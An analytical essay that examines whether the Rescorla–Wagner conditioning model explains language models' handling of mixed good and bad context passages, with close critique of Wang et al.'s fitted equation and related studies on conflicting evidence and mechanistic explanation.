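# Does the Rescorla–Wagner Model Describe How Language Models Work, or Only How They Behave?

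## The Rescorla–Wagner model and what it is asked to explain in language models

The Rescorla–Wagner model is an equation for how an animal learns that one event predicts another. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, two psychologists at Yale, published it in 1972, and researchers who study animal learning have compared new theories with it ever since. Since 2024, researchers have also fitted it, or closely related equations, to the behaviour of large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some have gone further and proposed that the equation describes what happens inside a language model. To judge that proposal, a reader needs to know something about the equation, the experiment that made it famous, and how a language model turns a prompt into an answer.

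### Conditioning and the equation

Pavlovian conditioning is learning from signals. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) gives a simple example in which a person hears a bell and then gets a puff of air in the eye, which makes them blink. After several pairings, the person blinks at the bell alone. The bell is a cue, the puff is the outcome, and each pairing is a trial.

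For a long time most psychologists thought that pairing was all it took. By the late 1960s several laboratories had results that did not fit, and Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe how Rescorla and Wagner built their model to make sense of them. It consists of one line:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta (\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

- $V_i$ is the associative strength of cue *i*, a number for how strongly that cue predicts the outcome. A new cue starts at zero. $\Delta V_i$ is the change in that number on one trial.
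- $\alpha_i$ is the salience of the cue, between 0 and 1. A loud bell has a higher value than a faint one.
- $\beta$ is a learning rate that belongs to the outcome, also between 0 and 1.
- $\lambda$ is the most strength that the outcome can support. A stronger puff has a higher $\lambda$, and on a trial with no puff $\lambda$ is zero.
- $\Sigma V$ is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on that trial. Absent cues do not enter the sum, and their own strengths stay as they were.

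The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is the actual outcome minus the outcome that the cues together predicted. Larger errors produce more learning. Psychologists call this an error correction rule because learning shrinks the error over many trials (Gluck, 2007).

The error can also be negative, in which case strengths fall, sometimes below zero. Suppose cue A already predicts shock, and the experimenter then presents A and B together with no shock. The summed strength is positive and $\lambda$ is zero, so the error is negative, and the strength of B, which started at zero, becomes negative. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, count this among the model's successes, because animals do treat such a cue as a sign of safety and respond less to other cues that predict shock when it is present.

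### Blocking

The most important experiment here is by Leon Kamin of McMaster University in Canada. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), Kamin used hungry rats that had learned to press a bar for food. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so Kamin could measure fear by how much the rat pressed the bar. He divided the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue has no effect, and a ratio near zero means the rat has almost stopped pressing.

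One group of rats had sixteen trials of a noise followed by shock, then eight trials of the noise and a light together, again followed by shock. When Kamin tested the light alone, their median ratio was 0.45, which is hardly any fear. A control group that had only the eight trials with noise and light together had a ratio of 0.05. Both groups had seen the light followed by shock eight times, but the earlier training with the noise had blocked the first group's learning about the light. On this test, those rats scored about the same as a third group (0.44) for which the light had never been paired with shock.

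The rats noticed the light. On the trial where it first appeared, before any shock could follow, they pressed the bar somewhat more than they had during the noise alone. This ruled out Kamin's first guess, that they had failed to notice it. He then proposed that an animal learns from a shock only if the shock surprises it. The noise already predicted the shock, so the rats had nothing to learn from the light.

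The Rescorla–Wagner equation turns surprise into arithmetic. Let $\alpha\beta$ be 0.3 for both cues and let $\lambda$ be 1. On the first trial with A alone the error is 1, so $V_A$ goes to 0.3. On the second trial the error is 0.7, A gains 0.21, and $V_A$ stands at 0.51. Each trial removes 30% of whatever error remains, so after eight trials

$$V_A = 1 - 0.7^8 = 0.942.$$

Now A and B appear together. The error on the first joint trial is 1 − (0.942 + 0), or 0.058, and each cue gains 0.3 times that, about 0.017. Over the joint trials, they split the 0.058 equally, so B ends near 0.03. If A had not been trained first, both cues would have started from zero and split the whole of $\lambda$, ending at 0.5 each.

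The same arithmetic accounts for some of Kamin's other results. B's final strength is half of the error left after the first phase, so B reaches 0.35 if that phase has one trial of A alone and 0.12 if it has four. Kamin likewise found that blocking grew smoothly with the amount of earlier training. He also found that blocking nearly vanished if the shock rose from 1 to 4 milliamperes when the light was added (the ratio was 0.14). In the equation, a stronger shock is a higher $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ doubles at that point, the error rises to 1.058 and B reaches about 0.53.

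Older rules, such as the one Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in the 1950s, also had learning slow down as a cue approached a ceiling. But they compared the outcome with the strength of the one cue being updated, $\lambda - V_i$, and ignored the others. With eight trials in each phase, the two kinds of rule give these values for B:

| Error term | B, after A was trained first | B, with no earlier training |
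| --- | --- | --- |
| Summed over cues present, $\lambda - \Sigma V$ | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Separate for each cue, $\lambda - V_i$ | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With a single cue, the two rules are identical because the sum has only one term. Both produce the same curve (0.3, 0.51, 0.657 and so on), so single-cue data can't favour one over the other. That is why the model owes much of its reputation to blocking and none to the learning curve. Pearce and Bouton call the summed term "by far the most important feature" of the theory. Evidence that a system follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule in particular, and not just some rule that levels off, has to show that its cues share an error.

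Blocking can also be explained without a shared error. In Nicholas Mackintosh's 1975 theory, each cue has its own error, and blocking occurs because animals stop attending to cues that predict the outcome worse than the other cues present. Pearce and Bouton review evidence for both accounts and conclude that blocking probably has more than one cause.

The model also gets some results wrong. A rat that has repeatedly heard a tone with nothing following it is later slow to learn that the tone predicts shock, an effect called latent inhibition. According to the equation, those early trials should have no effect, because the rat predicts nothing and gets nothing, so there is no error to learn from. Even so, Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) describe the 1972 model in *PALMS*, a software package for simulating such theories, as the baseline against which researchers compare the others.

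### The same rule in engineering

Before Rescorla and Wagner proposed their model, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a procedure in 1960 for adjusting the weights of a simple adaptive system. The procedure, now usually called the delta rule, changes each weight by a learning rate times the prediction error. Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981 that the Rescorla–Wagner model was nearly identical to it. *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (Milin, Tucker and Divjak, 2020) traces the match to the model's summed term, which lets all the cues present contribute to one prediction.

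The Rescorla–Wagner rule follows from the general goal of reducing the squared error, $(\lambda - \Sigma V)^2$. The small change to the strengths that reduces this error fastest moves the strength of every cue present in proportion to $\lambda - \Sigma V$ and leaves absent cues alone. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives the model this way, as gradient descent (repeated small steps that each reduce the error as fast as possible). Any system that predicts by adding up its inputs and learns by gradient descent on squared error will therefore behave like the Rescorla–Wagner model, even if it wasn't designed to.

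In 1988 Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower built a small network that learned to diagnose invented diseases from symptoms, using the delta rule to update its weights after every patient. Siegel and Allan report that the network, like people, diagnosed a rare disease too often when a symptom pointed equally to a rare disease and a common one. The Rescorla–Wagner equation described this network's mechanism because Gluck and Bower had built the network to use it.

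Language models are also trained by gradient descent. A program compares the model's prediction of the next piece of text with the actual next piece, and adjusts billions of weights to reduce the error. For the weights of the final layer, the adjustment even has the delta-rule form, an error multiplied by an input. But the claim at issue is about what happens after training. The studies that fit the Rescorla–Wagner model to language models examine how an already trained model responds to a prompt.

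### From prompt to answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The layers transform the vectors using the model's weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use. The model uses the resulting vector at the last position to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

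Attention moves information between tokens. In the standard form, softmax attention, the model uses each token's vector to compute three more, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it matches that token's query against its own key and the keys of all the tokens before it, which gives one score per token. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get positive weights that add up to one. Finally, it averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another set of weights, which are fixed, and adds the result to the token's vector. Earlier tokens stay available throughout. Because the attention weights must add up to one, a bigger weight for one token means smaller weights for the rest. This is a kind of competition, but it involves no outcome and no error. Researchers have since run blocking tests on attention layers.

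In this way a prompt can change what the model does without changing any weight. If the prompt contains a few worked examples, the model's answer to a new case shifts to fit them. This is in-context learning, and it makes conditioning experiments easy to write as text. Siegel and Allan describe a task in which people read which foods a fictitious patient ate and whether an allergic reaction followed, then judge the connection. A blocking version for a language model might have eight lines in which the patient eats shrimp and gets a rash, then eight in which the patient eats shrimp and peaches and gets a rash. The last line asks whether peaches alone will cause a rash. The probability that the model gives to "yes" is the measure of learning, as bar pressing was in Kamin's experiments.

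Besides examples, the cues can be passages of text. Many products search a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and put them before the question in the prompt. Some passages help and others are wrong or offensive, and each kind can be treated as a cue that pulls the answer in its own direction. Wang and colleagues did this in September 2025, when they fitted an altered Rescorla–Wagner equation to models given relevant and inappropriate text together.

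### Learning over trials, answering in one pass

The equation is difficult to apply to a language model because it describes change from trial to trial. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a rat carries into its ninth trial only the associative strengths left by the first eight, not a record of the trials themselves. A language model given sixteen lines about shrimp and peaches processes the whole prompt in one pass, so it has no ninth trial in this sense. It can attend to every line when it gives its probability, and its weights don't change. In a new conversation, it has no information about the patient unless the software pastes the old text back in.

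It isn't obvious what should count as a trial when someone fits the equation to a language model. A trial could be one line of a growing prompt, with a new measurement after each line. It could also be a step in some quantity, such as the share of misleading text, across many separate prompts. In that case the points on the curve come from runs that have no order in time, so an equation that fits them describes something other than learning over time.

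The equation could still describe what happens inside a language model. The vectors change from layer to layer and differ from token to token, and some part of them could hold a running estimate of how strongly peaches predict a rash. But $V$ would have to be in this activity, which lasts only as long as the prompt does, whereas theorists of conditioning usually think of $V$ as the strength of a lasting connection. They have not settled what the equation describes inside a rat, either. Pearce and Bouton note that it can be read as a rule for how associations between internal representations grow, but that it leaves open what those representations consist of and how they influence performance.

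Saying that the Rescorla–Wagner model describes a language model could mean two things. It could mean that the equation summarises the language model's outputs, so that when the cues in the prompt are changed, the formula gives roughly the right probabilities. Or it could mean that the network computes something like $V$ for each cue, adds these values up, compares the total with the outcome and uses the difference to revise them. In the prompt about shrimp and peaches, a low probability of a rash after peaches would be enough for the claim about outputs. For the claim about computation, the probability would have to be low because, somewhere in the network's layers, shrimp already predicted the rash and left no error to raise the value of $V$ for peaches.

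## The study that fitted the model to mixed prompts

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to apply the Rescorla–Wagner equation to language models. They studied what a model does with a prompt that mixes useful passages with bad ones, and found that a little bad text does far more harm than its share of the prompt would suggest. They proposed an altered version of the equation to predict this pattern. They posted the paper in September 2025 as *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, and EMNLP, a conference on language processing, published it that November as *Rescorla-Wagner Steering of LLMs for Undesired Behaviors over Disproportionate Inappropriate Context*.

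The finding mostly holds up, but the derivation of the equation contains an algebra error. Once that is corrected, the standard Rescorla–Wagner model predicts no effect. Wang and colleagues in effect fitted a curve that rises quickly and levels off, which many other rules would also produce.

### Twenty passages and a question

The test collection has 7,607 questions, each with a few short passages, some useful and some bad. The largest category of bad text is false statements of fact (3,398 questions), such as the claim that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. The rest are fake news (1,964), private details such as a person's age or marital status (1,470) and hate speech (775). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the questions and the reference answers, and three annotators checked a sample of 100 from each category.

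Wang and colleagues tested how the damage grows by giving models twenty passages at a time and raising the share of bad ones from 0% to 95%, one passage per step. Language models often give extra weight to text in certain positions, so the researchers rotated every passage through every position and averaged the results. GPT-4o then scored each answer for consistency (agreement with the reference answer) and cleanliness (absence of the bad text). Response quality is the average of these two scores, out of 100.

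One fake-news item among twenty accurate passages lowered GPT-4o's response quality by 23%. The table gives response quality for three small open models and scores on a separate coding task. In that task, a model writes a function that computes a polynomial, using helper code from the prompt. The bad passages are helpers with planted bugs.

| Share of bad text | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 75% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
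| Qwen2 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 54.3 | 47.8 |
| Phi-2 | 72.1 | 66.0 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (code) | 100 | 90 | 80 | 74 | 58 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (code) | 97 | 95 | 86 | 88 | 86 | 76 |

The main result is that, for the three small models, the first passage does more damage than any later one. The effect is large enough to matter to anyone building a product that feeds web pages to a model.

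The scores are rough, though. When human raters re-marked some answers to mixed prompts by Google's Gemma-2, they gave 70.0 for cleanliness, where GPT-4o had given 55.3. Besides lowering accuracy, raising the share of bad text also means repeating one claim more often, under less reputable source names. Each question has only a few distinct passages, so the researchers filled the twenty slots with repeats. In one example, about survival rates for prostate cancer, sixteen slots alternate between two wordings of the same false claim, with source labels such as 4chan and Infowars. The four accurate slots have labels such as United Nations and World Bank.

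In another example, about Barack Obama's winning margins in a congressional district, the supposedly fake passages give the same two margins as the accurate ones, so a model could lose cleanliness marks for a correct answer.

### The curve they fitted

Wang and colleagues fitted the equation to the answers to a different prompt, not to any row of that table. This prompt instructs the language model to act as an advertising analyst, read ads for two car rental companies, and give, to four digits, the probability of choosing each company. The probability it gives for a company rises with that company's share of the ads.

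The researchers used one set of prompts to sample points on this curve and fitted the equation's coefficients to them by regression. They then used the fitted equation to predict the responses of three language models. Fitting on a separate set of prompts is good practice because it makes the equation less likely to match just by fitting noise. But they show the match only in a graph and say that the predictions "closely match" the outputs, without giving a goodness-of-fit figure or trying a rival curve. For response quality, they say only that the sharp early drop validates the pattern.

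In the adapted Rescorla–Wagner model, $V_i$ is the probability that the language model bases its output on text of type *i*. In the car rental test, $V_i$ is instead a number that the language model writes when asked, which need not equal any probability it computes internally. The derivation also assumes that these values add up to one. The data could not have contradicted this assumption, because the prompt tells the language model to make its two numbers add up to one.

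### Redoing the algebra

The adapted equation starts from the 1972 model, with one extra coefficient:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \Big(\lambda - V_i - \gamma \sum_{j \neq i} V_j\Big)$$

The new coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much the other cues affect the error for cue *i*. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the original Rescorla–Wagner model, and with $\gamma = 0$ each cue has its own error.

Wang and colleagues then assume that the strengths behave like probabilities and add up to 1, and they set $\lambda$ to 1 as well. The strengths of all the other cues therefore add up to $1 - V_i$. Substituting this gives

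$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \big[(1 - V_i) - \gamma(1 - V_i)\big] = \alpha_i \beta (1 - \gamma)(1 - V_i).$$

The September paper instead has

$$\Delta V_i \approx \frac{\alpha_i \beta}{1 - \gamma}(1 - V_i),$$

with a division where there should be a multiplication.

The slip doesn't affect the fitted curve, because regression estimates everything in front of $(1 - V_i)$ as a single number, $k$, and finds the same $k$ either way. But it matters a lot for interpreting the curve. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the correct factor halves the change and the printed one doubles it. As $\gamma$ rises towards 1, competition between cues gets stronger. The correct factor shrinks to zero, so competition slows learning, while the printed factor grows without limit, so competition speeds it up. At $\gamma = 1$, which the paper gives as the usual setting, the correct equation predicts no change and the printed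 one divides by zero.

The Rescorla–Wagner model should predict the zero here, because it is an example of blocking. Suppose $\alpha\beta$ is 0.3 and a language model has had nineteen trials with accurate text. The accurate text then has a strength of $1 - 0.7^{19}$, or about 0.999. A bad passage added at this point gains 0.3 times the remaining error, or about 0.0003. With $k = 0.3$, the fitted equation would give the same passage 0.3, roughly a thousand times as much.

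In Kamin's experiment, the rats learned almost nothing about the light, even though it was the novel stimulus. This result conflicts with the lesson Wang and colleagues draw from the model, that animals learn most readily about novel and infrequent stimuli.

One could read the equation more charitably by dropping the assumption about the sum, treating the bad text as a single cue and letting $k$ be $\alpha\beta$. The algebra then works, because a cue presented alone obeys $\Delta V = \alpha\beta(\lambda - V)$ in the original model, which has the same form as the fitted curve. But no other cue would then enter the error term, and Bush and Mosteller's older rule gives the same single-cue curve.

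The paper brings competition back in a further step, which rescales the other strengths after $V_i$ rises so that they all still add up to 1. Since the fitted equation closes a fraction $k$ of the gap between $V_i$ and 1, the rescaling multiplies every other strength by $1 - k$. This is the standard form of Bush and Mosteller's linear operator, in which the boosted response moves a fixed fraction of the way to certainty and the others shrink in proportion. The cues compete here because probabilities must add up to 1, not because they share a prediction error. Nothing in the prompt corresponds to the shock in Kamin's experiment, since no outcome follows the ads that could be better or worse than they predicted.

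On either reading, then, the study never tests the summed error term, the part of the model that sets it apart from its predecessors.

### One prompt, two predictions

The equation gives the change in $V_i$ when one more passage of type *i* arrives. In the experiments, however, every prompt has twenty passages. Each step along the curve requires a new prompt, with one fewer good passage and one more bad one, and the model is run on it from scratch.

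The equation can therefore give different strengths for the same prompt. If $k$ is 0.3 for both kinds of text, and an experimenter starts with twenty good passages and replaces ten of them, one at a time, with bad ones, the bad text ends with a strength of $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 0.97. If the experimenter instead starts with twenty bad passages and replaces ten with good ones, the good text ends at 0.97 and the bad text at 0.03. Both routes produce the same prompt, with ten passages of each kind, and the language model gets no information about which route was taken. The equation gives a definite answer only because someone has chosen the starting conditions, as Wang and colleagues do for their predictions.

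One could instead treat the twenty passages within a single prompt as twenty trials. Each passage then reduces the influence of all the earlier ones, so the last passages count most. But if every passage appears equally often in every position, as in the tests of response quality, these differences average out, and the influence of bad text rises linearly with its share of the prompt. It rises more steeply at the start only if bad passages have a larger $k$ than good ones. In that case, the outsized effect of the first bad passage would come from some property of bad text, not from its rarity.

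### Does the quality curve have the right shape?

Setting all this aside, we can ask only whether response quality falls as the fitted equation predicts. If quality drops in proportion to the strength of the bad text, each added bad passage should lower quality by a fixed fraction of its remaining distance to some floor.

The first bad passage lowers Qwen2's quality score from 74.1 to 61.9. If the floor is the model's lowest score, 47.8, this reduces the distance to the floor from 26.3 to 14.1 points, or to 54% of what it was. If each later passage reduced the remaining distance by the same proportion, quality would fall to 50.0 at a 20% share of bad passages and 48.0 at 40%. The observed scores are higher, at 57.1 and 56.4.

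A curve with a floor near 55 fits the middle of the range better. It predicts 55.3 at a 20% share and 55.0 at 40%, both within two points of the data. But a curve of this kind can't start falling again once it has leveled off, so it stays at 55 while the measured scores fall from 54.3 at 75% to 47.8 at 95%.

Phi-2 departs further from the predicted levelling-off. Its quality is nearly flat between 20% and 75% bad text, then falls by 10.8 points over the last four steps, more than the 6.1 points it lost to the first bad passage. This may be because useful text is running out, since only one good passage remains at 95%. Llama-3.2 loses seven points at the first step and then stays roughly level. A levelling-off curve can match this, but so can a rule that any bad text lowers quality by seven points. On the coding task, Wang and colleagues describe both models as stabilising once errors dominate,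 but GPT-3.5 loses 27 points between 0% and 45%, and another 35 between 45% and 95%.

Given this mismatch, the two sets of results clearly share only the sharp early drop. The mismatch doesn't refute the fit to the car rental probabilities, which are a different measurement.

### From an analogy to a mechanism

Wang and colleagues are fairly careful about how far the analogy goes. They call animal learning and the use of context in language models "fundamentally different in nature", and write in their limitations section that "the connection remains approximate". They are bolder elsewhere, saying that their analysis characterises the model's "internal prioritization mechanism" and, on their project page, that "RW conditioning explains the dynamics".

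Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, go further in *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*. They call the outsized effect of rare text "associative amplification" and describe it as an underlying mechanism in the attention layers. They say a surprising passage produces a large prediction error, and attention shifts towards that passage to reduce the error, "mimicking a one-step Rescorla–Wagner update". The author copy dates from January 2026, and *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published the article in March.

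The article offers two experiments in support. In one, the researchers added excerpts of non-standard Swahili, making up less than 5% of the context, and the model made fewer errors on such language. In the other, poisoned text, often under 3% of the retrieved documents, made answers less accurate or more toxic. Both experiments measure outputs. Zhang and colleagues report no attention weights and no internal quantity that rises and falls with prediction error. A simpler explanation for the Swahili result is that the excerpts contain information the model needs. Showing that rarity matters would require making the same excerpt rare in one prompt and common in another.

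The two papers also explain the effect differently. Wang and colleagues treat salience as a constant for each type of text, and say a rare type gains quickly because its low $V_i$ has a long way to rise. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to $\alpha_i$, arguing that novel passages have unusually high salience because they differ statistically from the text around them. These explanations predict different results when one passage in twenty disagrees with the rest but uses the same style and vocabulary. Its low $V_i$ should give it a large effect, but if the effect depends on salience, its ordinary style should make it weaker.

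The equations also cannot be combined. Zhang and colleagues use the original error term, $\lambda - \Sigma V$. Wang and colleagues assume that the strengths are probabilities that add up to 1 and that $\lambda$ is 1. Under those assumptions the error is always zero, and multiplying it by a high salience still gives zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by describing $\lambda$ as the language model's expectation about the next token, which can differ from what a passage suggests. But in the 1972 model, $\lambda$ stands for the outcome that actually occurred, and $\Sigma V$ is the expectation.

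Zhang and colleagues say that the Rescorla–Wagner framework gives "a conceptual analogy" and that a full computational model doesn't exist yet. That is hard to reconcile with calling the framework a mechanism. At most, the experiments support the claim that small amounts of certain text can change a model's outputs a lot.

### Why the success of RW-Steering is no test

The September paper also includes a remedy called RW-Steering, which works well. It uses fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Each example pairs a mixed prompt with a target response that first lists the numbers of the reliable passages and then answers the question using only those. The researchers add examples with at most three bad passages, in varying positions, because they expect a small amount of bad text to do the most damage.

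After this training, Qwen2's response quality stayed between 74.1 and 78.2 at every share of bad text. When 95% of the text was bad, it was 76.2, compared with 47.8 without the training. A simpler method, in which the model labels bad passages and software deletes them before the model answers, reached only 55.5. The best model's quality rose by 39.8% on average.

None of this depends on the equation. The training uses the ordinary language-model objective, predicting the next token of the target response, which contains no $V$, $\alpha$ or $\lambda$. The equation contributes only the idea of training on lightly contaminated prompts, which follows equally well from the first two columns of the table. Someone who thought a single bad passage triggers a fixed penalty would have chosen the same examples.

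The equation could also have accommodated any result. One can explain the rise in quality after training by saying that the bad text's salience fell to zero, but if quality had stayed low, one could have said that its salience stayed high. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples that covered every share of bad text from 0% to 95%, without the list of reliable passages. This improved the curve too, although they doubt the improvement would carry over to mixtures outside the training data.

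A sample output in the paper gives another reason for caution about what the training taught. Given a prompt with twenty passages about Obama's margins, the fine-tuned Qwen2 lists passages numbered up to 32 as reliable. It then answers that the margin neither increased nor decreased, although it fell from 8.2 to 5.6 points. The paper's heading labels this output a success. One bad example is weak evidence about the average results, but it shows that the model can write what looks like a check of the passages without checking them.

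### Majority and minority evidence in other studies

Wang and colleagues summarise their result as "a strong tendency to incorporate information that is less prevalent in the context". Other studies of conflicting evidence mostly find that the more common claim has the advantage.

For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web passages, about nine per question. When given all the passages for a question, four models agreed with the majority of the passages 68% to 73% of the time. Some of this agreement probably comes from training. Llama-3.1-70B's average probability of "yes" was 0.681 without passages and 0.688 with all of them, so the passages can't have changed the average much.

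Naphade's experiments on repetition are more informative because they vary the evidence and measure how the answer changes. When every passage opposed the model's initial view, several paraphrases of one passage changed the answer more often than the same number of distinct passages. The rates were 75.6% and 63.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paraphrases also did better in the other three models. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct passages worked better when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. The later copies therefore still mattered, which fits poorly with the idea that a claim gains little once it is already prominent. However, when the prompt began with one passage on each side, extra paraphrases soon stopped having much effect on Llama, which does look like a curve levelling off.

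Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and products, so that their training could not favour either claim. The models generally preferred claims labelled as coming from a government or newspaper over those from individuals or social media users, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. In the mixed prompts of Wang and colleagues, good and bad text differ in both source label and number of repeats. A model's reaction to a lone passage from 4chan could therefore reflect the label, the claim or its rarity, and their design doesn't separate these.

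The effect of a single contrary document also depends on how it is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments in which a document contradicted what a model had learned in training. When researchers swapped a wrong name into an existing passage, models ignored it about 47% of the time. When the false passage was fluent and coherent, models changed their answer about 96% of the time. One could fit this difference by giving coherent text a higher $\alpha$, but the equation provides no way to work out that value beforehand.

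These results are consistent with the early drop in response quality. One bad passage among twenty can have more than a twentieth of the influence and still have less than the other nineteen combined. Qwen2 kept most of its response quality when the share of bad passages was 5%, so "disproportionate" fairly describes the damage. The studies of repetition are evidence against the much stronger claim that models generally favor whatever is rarer.

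The effect of more evidence also varies with the task. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) used questions about fictional facts with up to five supporting documents. These were copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or independent texts from different genres. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) summarise an experiment of this kind by Ross and colleagues, in which diverse documents improved accuracy much more than copies and paraphrases, which added little. This is nearly the reverse of Naphade's finding, but Ross and colleagues measured whether models found a correct answer, while Naphade measured whether they abandoned an opinion.

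Even the amount of evidence is hard to define. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested how far new observations of H and T outcomes move a model's estimate of their rate. A slope of 1 would mean that the estimate moves one for one with the rate in the new evidence. For Qwen3.8-27B, the slope was 0.80 to 0.89 when the prompt gave the new observations as a count, but only 0.23 to 0.47 when it listed them one by one. In an associative model, sixteen listed observations are sixteen trials, but it isn't clear how many trials a sentence reporting sixteen observations should be.

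Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this problem. They kept the same 160 words of evidence in the same order and changed only the number of records they divided them into. Splitting one source's text into four records raised the model's preference for that source's side by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Merging four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Splitting still raised the preference when they matched the headers, separators and length of the prompts. The horizontal axis of the mixed-prompt curve is a count of passages, so an experimenter could move a prompt along that axis and change the model's answer by cutting the same bad text into more pieces.

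## What it would mean for the model to describe a mechanism

When Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues write of a mechanism, they claim more than that the equation gives roughly the right outputs. It is hard to say what more the word adds, and philosophers of neuroscience have argued about this for years because the same problem comes up whenever someone fits an equation to a brain.

### Four claims

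In a 1982 book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying any system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, or the function it computes. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry the procedure out. Egan's *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* illustrates these levels with Marr's theory of how the visual system finds edges. At the computational level, the system calculates how fast light intensity changes across the image, because sharp changes often mark the boundaries of objects. This description leaves open which procedure the system follows and which cells carry it out.

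Someone might make a different claim about the Rescorla–Wagner model and a language model at each of Marr's levels. A weaker claim, about outputs alone, isn't at any of these levels.

| Claim | What *V* is | What the prediction error is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary: the equation reproduces the outputs | A number in the researcher's formula | A step in the researcher's own calculation |
| Problem: the network finds the cue strengths that best predict the outcomes | The correct answer to a problem | The quantity that the correct answer makes as small as possible |
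| Steps: the network gets its output by carrying out the equation | A value that the network holds for each cue and revises | A value that the network computes and uses to revise *V* |
| Parts: particular parts of the network carry those steps | A pattern in the vectors of a particular layer, for example | The activity of particular attention layers, for example |

The problem claim and the steps claim are easy to confuse because the Rescorla–Wagner rule reduces squared error. They lead to different predictions when Kamin's two phases are reversed. Suppose a rat has eight trials with A and B together and then eight with A alone, all followed by shock. The strengths that best fit all sixteen trials are 1 for A and 0 for B, whichever phase came first. With $\alpha\beta$ at 0.3, however, the equation brings both cues to 0.50 in the joint phase. Training with A alone then raises A to 0.97 and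 leaves B, which is absent, at 0.50. A network that gave B a strength of 0 would therefore have solved the problem without following the equation.

The car rental probabilities support at most the summary claim. Zhang and colleagues make the parts claim when they point to attention, but they present no evidence for the steps attention is supposed to carry out.

### The mapping requirement

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) gives the best-known rule for when a model describes a mechanism. Under this rule, a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts.

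In the prompt about shrimp and peaches, the condition on variables requires something in the network's activity that rises with each line about shrimp and levels off as $V$ does. The condition on causes is harder to meet. Suppose a researcher edited the network's activity just before the first line with both foods, lowering the strength of shrimp from 0.942 to 0.5. If the network runs on the equation, the two foods would then share an error of 0.5, so the strength of peaches should end near 0.25 instead of 0.03. Causal abstraction makes this condition precise by requiring interventions on a simple model to match interventions on parts of a complex system.

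A model can predict well without describing a mechanism. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) discusses Craver's example of the Hodgkin–Huxley equation, which relates voltage to the conductance of a nerve cell's ion channels. The equation predicts how the cell will behave in many conditions, including some nobody has tried. But it can't predict what would happen if someone interfered with the workings of the channels, because it doesn't describe how they work.

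Kaplan told Egan that a model can still explain partially if only some of its variables map onto parts of the mechanism. The Rescorla–Wagner model would partially explain a network that held a strength for each cue but revised it without computing an error, though the missing error computation is what distinguishes the model from its rivals.

### Explaining without naming the parts

Weiskopf thinks the mapping requirement would disqualify much good psychology, because cognitive models often contain components that don't correspond to any distinct part of the brain. For example, Hummel and Biederman's 1992 model of object recognition binds the parts of a seen object together with links that work at infinite speed. Nobody thinks the brain has such links, but distant groups of neurons do seem to fire in synchrony, and the links stand in for whatever synchronizes them.

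For Weiskopf, such a model still requires the brain to have some stable organisation, even if spread over many regions, that represents the right information and carries out the right processes. In a language model, $V$ could likewise be spread across many layers, but the network would still have to represent and update it. Weiskopf's argument therefore makes the parts claim less important but leaves the steps claim about as demanding as before.

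Egan goes further and defends explanations at Marr's computational level. For example, people can hold their eyes still in complete darkness for twenty seconds or more. The most plausible explanation is that a network in the brainstem tracks eye position by adding up the eyes' past movements. In the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's model of this network, only the state of the whole network represents the eye's position. The model fails the mapping requirement because no part of the network represents that position, but saying that the network adds up movements still seems explanatory.

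Critics of this view call such models mere descriptions. Egan replies that Kepler's laws describe how the planets move, but the planets don't compute them. A computational explanation also claims that the system produces its behaviour by computing a function. The Rescorla–Wagner function takes as inputs the cues present, their current strengths and the outcome. The car rental ads came with no outcome, so the language model could not have computed this function on that prompt, however well the curve fits.

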